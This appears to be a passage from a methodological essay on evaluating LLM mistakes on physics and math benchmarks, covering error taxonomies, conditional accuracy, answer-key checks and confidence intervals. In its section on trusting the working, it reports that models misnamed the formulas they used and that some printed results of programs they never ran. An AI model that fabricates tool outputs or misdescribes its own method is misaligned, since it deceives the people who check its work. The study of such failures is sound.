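These failures are neither clearly conceptual nor clearly computational. A calculator would not help, because the relation is wrong, and in AtmosCoder-Bench the computer was already doing the arithmetic. Teaching the model the rule would not help much either, because the model had just stated it. Conditional accuracy would probably classify these failures as computational.

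Some classifications accommodate these cases. Singha Roy, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs understand Math?*, have one label for an unrelated method and another for a suitable method that the model applies incorrectly. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* has a "strong-prior" label for errors in which the model uses a familiar result in place of the problem's conditions or its own result. The judge must consider this label before the calculation and conceptual ones, so some errors that would count as conceptual in a two-way division get the "strong-prior" label instead.

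### How far to trust the working and the labels

A model's description of its method can be false. In one AtmosCoder-Bench problem, the model must calculate how far downwind people could smell a factory's emissions, using Turner's coefficients for the spread of the plume. In 23 responses, the models used Briggs's equations instead, and 21 of those responses called the coefficients Turner's. Ran and colleagues left this problem out of their main failure statistics because several published formulas approximate Turner's charts, so the wrong answers may not be physics errors. But the description is still false in those 21 responses, and a coder who read only the explanation would miss it.

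They also found ten responses, all from ClimateGPT models and Qwen3.6-27B, that reported the output of a program the model had never run. In one, ClimateGPT-70B printed two matching "tests" with the result 0.05, but its program returns 0.2333 when run, and the right answer was 1.29. They found no such responses from leading models, but they searched only for certain wording in the final responses and did not search the reasoning.

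Here the program showed that the claim was false. Prose can't be checked this way, and the written steps may not be what produced the answer. Zhang and Graf found solutions with a wrong final answer but no clearly wrong step. For some commercial models, the provider returns only a summary of the reasoning, so outsiders can't read it in full.

Coders also disagree, and raw agreement can make their labels look more reliable than they are. Three people who labelled reasoning steps for *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a test with altered versions of familiar puzzles, agreed on 89% to 93% of labels. In Zhang and Graf's study, an expert checked labels for 70 steps and agreed with 91.5% of them, but Cohen's kappa for o1's labels was only 0.737. If both figures describe the same comparison, chance would produce about 68% agreement, because most steps are correct and both coders usually label them that way.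 GPT-4o's labels had a kappa of 0.366. The expert saw the models' labels before judging them, which may have raised both values.

Graders can disagree about a solution even when it is correct. In *PhysElite* (2026), a test with olympiad-level physics problems, two experts had an agreement rate of 0.95, while the rates for pairs of model judges ranged from 0.81 to 0.87. In one case, a model judge and a person both accepted the final answer but disagreed about how much explanation a step on entropy required.

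Model judges may also make the mistakes they are supposed to find. On an AtmosCoder-Bench problem about gravity on the rotating Earth, 27 of 48 runs gave the same wrong answer, which was exactly half the correct value. A judge prone to the same mistake could approve that answer unless it had a reliable reference solution.

Labeling only the first or most important error in a response can hide others. At level 6, Llama 3.2 3B made a logical error in 19.4% of responses and a calculation or copying error but no logical error in 68.8%, which leaves 11.8% correct. It therefore failed about 85% of the time when its logic was right. If it made calculation and copying errors at the same rate in the responses with logical errors, correcting every logical error would raise its accuracy only to about 15%.

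### Where the two methods should agree

For a single failed free-form problem, an evaluator can compare the written solution with the model's choice among the formulas.

| First error in the written solution | Model chooses the right formula | Model chooses a wrong formula |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong relation | The methods disagree: the model may have recognised a relation it didn't use, used an option cue or guessed | The methods agree on a conceptual error |
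| Right relation, wrong calculation | The methods agree on a computational error | The methods disagree: the model may have slipped, misread the symbols or met a faulty option |

The methods should agree when the model makes the same error each time, its working is faithful and the options contain no useful cues. Matching totals don't show that the methods agree on individual problems. In the earlier example, a model gave wrong numerical answers to 80 problems and chose the right formula for 64 of them, leaving 16 wrong choices. A coder might also find a wrong relation in 16 of the 80 solutions, but those could be 16 entirely different problems.

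A large disagreement can be informative even without matching individual problems. If the coder found 50 wrong relations, at least 34 of them would be on problems where the model chose the right formula, because it chose the wrong one only 16 times. Conditional accuracy would then have missed most of the conceptual errors. Imani and colleagues attributed 405B's low scores on formulas partly to gaps in understanding, but if the coder found that its numerical solutions mostly used the right relations, the symbolic format would be a likelier cause.

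None of these studies reports both conditional accuracy and step labels for the same responses, although Imani and colleagues come close with their manual check of 100 examples. Shrestha and colleagues make a partial comparison by taking calculations that models had got wrong inside word problems and asking for each one on its own. At level 2, where most numbers lie between 100 and 1,000, GPT-4o got 20 of 40 right.

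For those 20, the working shows an arithmetic error, but the model's answer to a separate arithmetic question, like the one in Cheng and colleagues' design, would suggest that it could do the calculation. Both results can be correct, because the model may get a product right when asked for it directly and still get it wrong in the middle of a longer solution.

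## How should an evaluator run the comparison on a current model?

A leading model now makes so few errors on textbook problems that an evaluator may struggle to collect enough to diagnose. It helps to know in advance how many are likely to be calculation errors.

### How well current models calculate

On the textbook problems of AtmosCoder-Bench, capable models scored at most three points higher with programs than in prose. Ran and colleagues also changed the numbers in 346 of the 436 problems, and no model's accuracy with programs changed significantly, so the models were probably not just repeating memorized textbook answers. The main drawback of prose was that it took about 1.5 times as many tokens over a full run.

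Code can make a larger difference on competition mathematics. *SymCode*, by Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal, reports that accuracy rose by up to 13.6 percentage points when models solved problems by writing programs for an algebra library instead of reasoning in prose. That gain is the largest rather than a typical one, and part of it may come from a change of method. Results for weaker models may also not carry over to the best ones. In *ASyMOB*, a benchmark of 35,368 symbolic mathematics problems, most models' performance collapsed after minor changes to the problems, but the top systems behaved differently.

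On textbook problems, faulty questions may fill much of a leading model's list of failures, as they did for GPT-5.6-Sol.

### The procedure

1. Choose problems with a single part and a calculated answer, from as many templates as possible. They should be hard enough for the model to fail a useful number. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, likewise warns that benchmarks that are too easy or too hard are no use for comparing models.

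2. Write all versions of a problem from the same set of values. Only the final request and the options should differ.

3. Check the answer keys. Where a textbook gave no answer, Ran and colleagues required three leading models to reach the same result independently, and then had people verify it. This step matters because a wrong key can look like a computational error if the model fails to calculate the faulty answer but picks it from the list.

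4. Check the options for cues and for a second right answer. The automated checker from Balepur and colleagues can help, but its best judge, GPT-5, agreed with people on only 82% of labels for shortcuts, so a person should confirm what it flags.

5. Test the graders. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* ran its grader on the official answers first and dropped any that the grader could not handle. It also rounded the official answer to as many significant figures as the model gave. If the key to the fan problem were stored as 5.24 rad/s², this rule would accept "5" but reject the more exact 5.236, so keys need full precision. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises checking automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample.

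6. Fix the model version, the reasoning budget, the output limit and the sampling settings for all versions. Record whether the model could run code or use other tools.

7. Run each version several times (five is a reasonable start), with every question in a new session so that the model can't see its earlier answers.

8. Save one row for every response, with the problem, template, version, run, full text and grade, and a note if the answer was cut off. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes a free Python library that works from a similar table.

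### Why the failures need fresh runs

The evaluator uses the first run of version A to list the problems the model failed. That run can't also count toward the retest baseline, because the list contains only problems the model failed then.

The bias can be large. Suppose 1,000 problems in version A are equally hard for a model, which has an 80% chance of solving each one. The evaluator runs version A five times and lists the problems that the model failed at least three times. About 58 problems will make the list by chance. In those five runs, the model's success rate on the listed problems is about 38%, and it can't exceed 40% because the model solved each of them at most twice.

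If the model also has an 80% chance of solving version B, changing the format will seem to correct 42 percentage points more of the failures than asking again. A fresh run of version A would show no such benefit, because the model would solve about 80% of the listed problems in that format too.

The evaluator can use all five runs by selecting the failures from each run in turn, using the other four as the retest baseline, and averaging the five results. All runs of version B can count towards conditional accuracy, provided they weren't used to choose the problems.

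The retest baseline depends on the model's consistency, which overall accuracy doesn't measure. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, describes two tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. The models were more consistent on individual questions about simple tables than on those about logical validity. Failures on the table questions would therefore recur more often, so their retest baseline would be lower.

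### How many failures are enough?

Conditional accuracy uses only the failed problems, so a large benchmark can still give an imprecise result. If a model fails 5% of 1,000 problems, only 50 count toward the measure. If it gets 40 of those right on the other version, its conditional accuracy is 80%, but the true rate could be quite different.

The Wilson interval is a good way to express this uncertainty. For a success rate p among n problems, its centre and half-width are:

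centre = (p + z²/2n)/(1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)/(1 + z²/n)

A 95% interval uses z = 1.96. With p = 0.80 and n = 50, the centre is 0.779 and the half-width is 0.109, so the interval runs from about 67% to 89%. If the guess rate is 25% and there are no slips, the conceptual share could be from 15% to 44%.

The table shows how the interval narrows with more failures.

| Problems, if the model fails 5% | Failures | Right on the other version | 95% interval for conditional accuracy | Conceptual share (g = 0.25, no slips) |
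|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 8 | 49–94% | 8–68% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 67–89% | 15–44% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 80 | 71–87% | 18–39% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 200 | 75–84% | 21–34% |

If a model fails only 1% of problems, the evaluator would need five times as many problems for the same precision. Harder problems would yield enough failures from a smaller set, but the diagnosis would then apply to those harder problems.

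The more familiar interval, which uses the normal distribution, is too narrow for samples of this size. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small evaluations in which they knew the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals performed well. If a model failed 50 questions in one version and answered all 50 correctly in the other, the normal interval would have zero width, while the Wilson interval would run from 93% to 100%.

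Rerunning the same 50 problems helps only up to a point, because it does not reduce the noise from the choice of questions, which Wang calls data variance.

### Variants of one template are not independent

An evaluator could use SymPyBench's programs to produce thousands of extra problems by drawing new numbers. But a model that misunderstands the fan problem will probably fail most variants of it, so twenty such failures are much weaker evidence than failures on twenty different problems.

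Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect with a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on school problems generated from templates. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems. The standard deviation of the score across sets was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set had ten variants from each of ten templates.

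Statisticians describe the loss of information by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of problems per template, and ρ is the correlation between results on problems from the same template. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74. Suppose the 50 failures come from ten templates, five from each. With the same ρ, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.74, or about 4, so the 50 failures carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. The interval for conditional accuracy widens to about 52–94%, and the interval for the conceptual share to 9–63%. This is only an illustration, because the correlation could be quite different for another model or for success after failure.

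The evaluator can allow for the dependence by resampling whole templates:

1. Draw templates at random from the test, putting each one back before the next draw, until there are as many as in the original.
2. For each template drawn, take all its problems with their results in every version and run.
3. Calculate conditional accuracy, unconditional accuracy and the retest baseline from this new set.
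4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the values for each quantity form its interval.

This also prevents repeated answers to one problem from counting as independent evidence. The *evalci* library can resample whole groups in this way.

With few templates, however, the resulting interval is too narrow. In Qiu's tests, 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. For conditional accuracy, only templates with at least one failure count towards the number of templates. Multiplying the width of an ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, with ρ estimated from other data, brought coverage back to 93–98% in the main tests. Qiu tested this for accuracy on all problems, not for conditional accuracy.

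Each group should contain all the items derived from the same source. Qiu's templates had three levels of difficulty but all derived from the same 100 questions, so templates from different levels could come from the same question. In SymPyBench, all wordings and numerical variants of one original problem belong in the same group.

### What to report

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 problems, each from its own template, and the model fails 50 in free-form and 30 in MC-Symbolic. A minimal report would look like this:

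| Quantity | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both versions | 930 | – |
| Right only in free-form | 20 | – |
| Right only in MC-Symbolic | 40 | – |
| Wrong on both versions | 10 | – |
| MC-Symbolic accuracy, all problems | 97.0% | 96–98% |
| MC-Symbolic accuracy after free-form success | 97.9% | 97–99% |
| MC-Symbolic accuracy after free-form failure | 80% | 67–89% |
| Retest baseline, from a fresh free-form run | 60% | 46–72% |

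The evaluator should report the conceptual share as a range that covers both sampling error and uncertainty in the assumed guess and slip rates. If the guess rate could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.50 and the slip rate from 0 to 0.10, the share in this example lies between 2% and 66%. Reporting only the single figure of 27% would hide how much the estimate depends on these assumptions.

The intervals for conditional accuracy and the retest baseline overlap, but the difference may still be real. Both rates describe the same 50 problems, so a paired comparison is more sensitive. McNemar's test uses only the problems on which the two results differ. If 14 of the 50 were right only in MC-Symbolic and four only in the retest, the p-value would be 0.03. With 18 and eight, it would be 0.08, although the two success rates would still be 80% and 60%. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the totals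 alone, which is a good reason to publish the result for every problem.

Three formats give six conditional accuracies for each model, so a study of several models will produce some striking differences by chance. The evaluator should name the main comparison in advance or correct for the number of tests. Chandrahas reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were no longer significant after correcting for all 36 pairwise comparisons.

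The report should also state whether the intervals apply only to the problems tested or also to others like them. NIST calls these two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. A developer who wants to correct a model's errors will usually care about generalized accuracy, which requires the wider intervals from resampling templates.

### What the results can mean

In this table, A is the version the model failed and B is the multiple-choice version that follows.

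| Result | What it supports | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional accuracy is far above the retest baseline and close to unconditional accuracy | A adds a difficulty, such as calculation, or the options give the answer away | Ask for the formula without options |
| Conditional accuracy is above the retest baseline but well below accuracy after success on A | The versions share some difficulty, such as a missing concept, a hard problem or a wrong key | Recheck the keys, rerun the problems that failed twice and read the working |
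| Conditional accuracy and the retest baseline are both high and about equal | The model's answers vary between runs, and the change of format adds little | Read several solutions to each problem to see whether the relation or the calculation varies |
| Conditional accuracy and the retest baseline are both low | The failures are persistent, because of a missing concept, misleading wording or a wrong key | Recheck the keys, reword the problems and ask for the formula without options |
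| Conditional accuracy is below the retest baseline | B has a difficulty of its own, such as confusing symbols or a tempting option | Reorder the options, or ask for an unevaluated expression with the numbers left in |
| The model writes the right formula without options but still gives a wrong number | The error is probably computational or a formatting failure | Compare versions that differ only in arithmetic, units or grading |

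The example fits the second row, since the model chose the right formula for 80% of the problems it had failed and 97.9% of those it had solved. The evaluator might start with the ten problems the model failed twice. If three of them had wrong answer keys, removing those three would raise conditional accuracy from 80% to 85% (40 of 47) and lower the estimated conceptual share from 27% to 20%.

But checking only those ten would bias the result, because every faulty problem removed would raise conditional accuracy. Some of the 40 problems that the model got right on the second version may also have wrong keys, so the check should cover all 50 failures. A sample of the successes is worth checking too, since a wrong key can also credit a wrong answer.

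### When the comparison is not worth running

If the model solves nearly everything in version A, there will be too few failures for a useful percentage. With ten failures, reading the ten solutions is quicker and more informative. If the model fails nearly everything in A, conditional accuracy will be almost the same as unconditional accuracy.

Extreme results on version B are just as unhelpful. If B is very easy, the lower limit described earlier guarantees a high conditional accuracy. If B is very hard, conditional accuracy has a low upper limit. For example, a model that fails 40% of problems in A and solves only 3% in B can't have a conditional accuracy above 7.5% (3/40).

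Changing the format also reveals little when the retest baseline is high. If the model solves 90% of its failed problems when asked again in the same format, switching formats can raise that rate by at most ten percentage points. The evaluator would do better to find out why the model's answers vary.

Sometimes the developer only needs to decide one thing, such as whether to give the model a calculator. The evaluator can answer that question directly by running the same problems with and without one.
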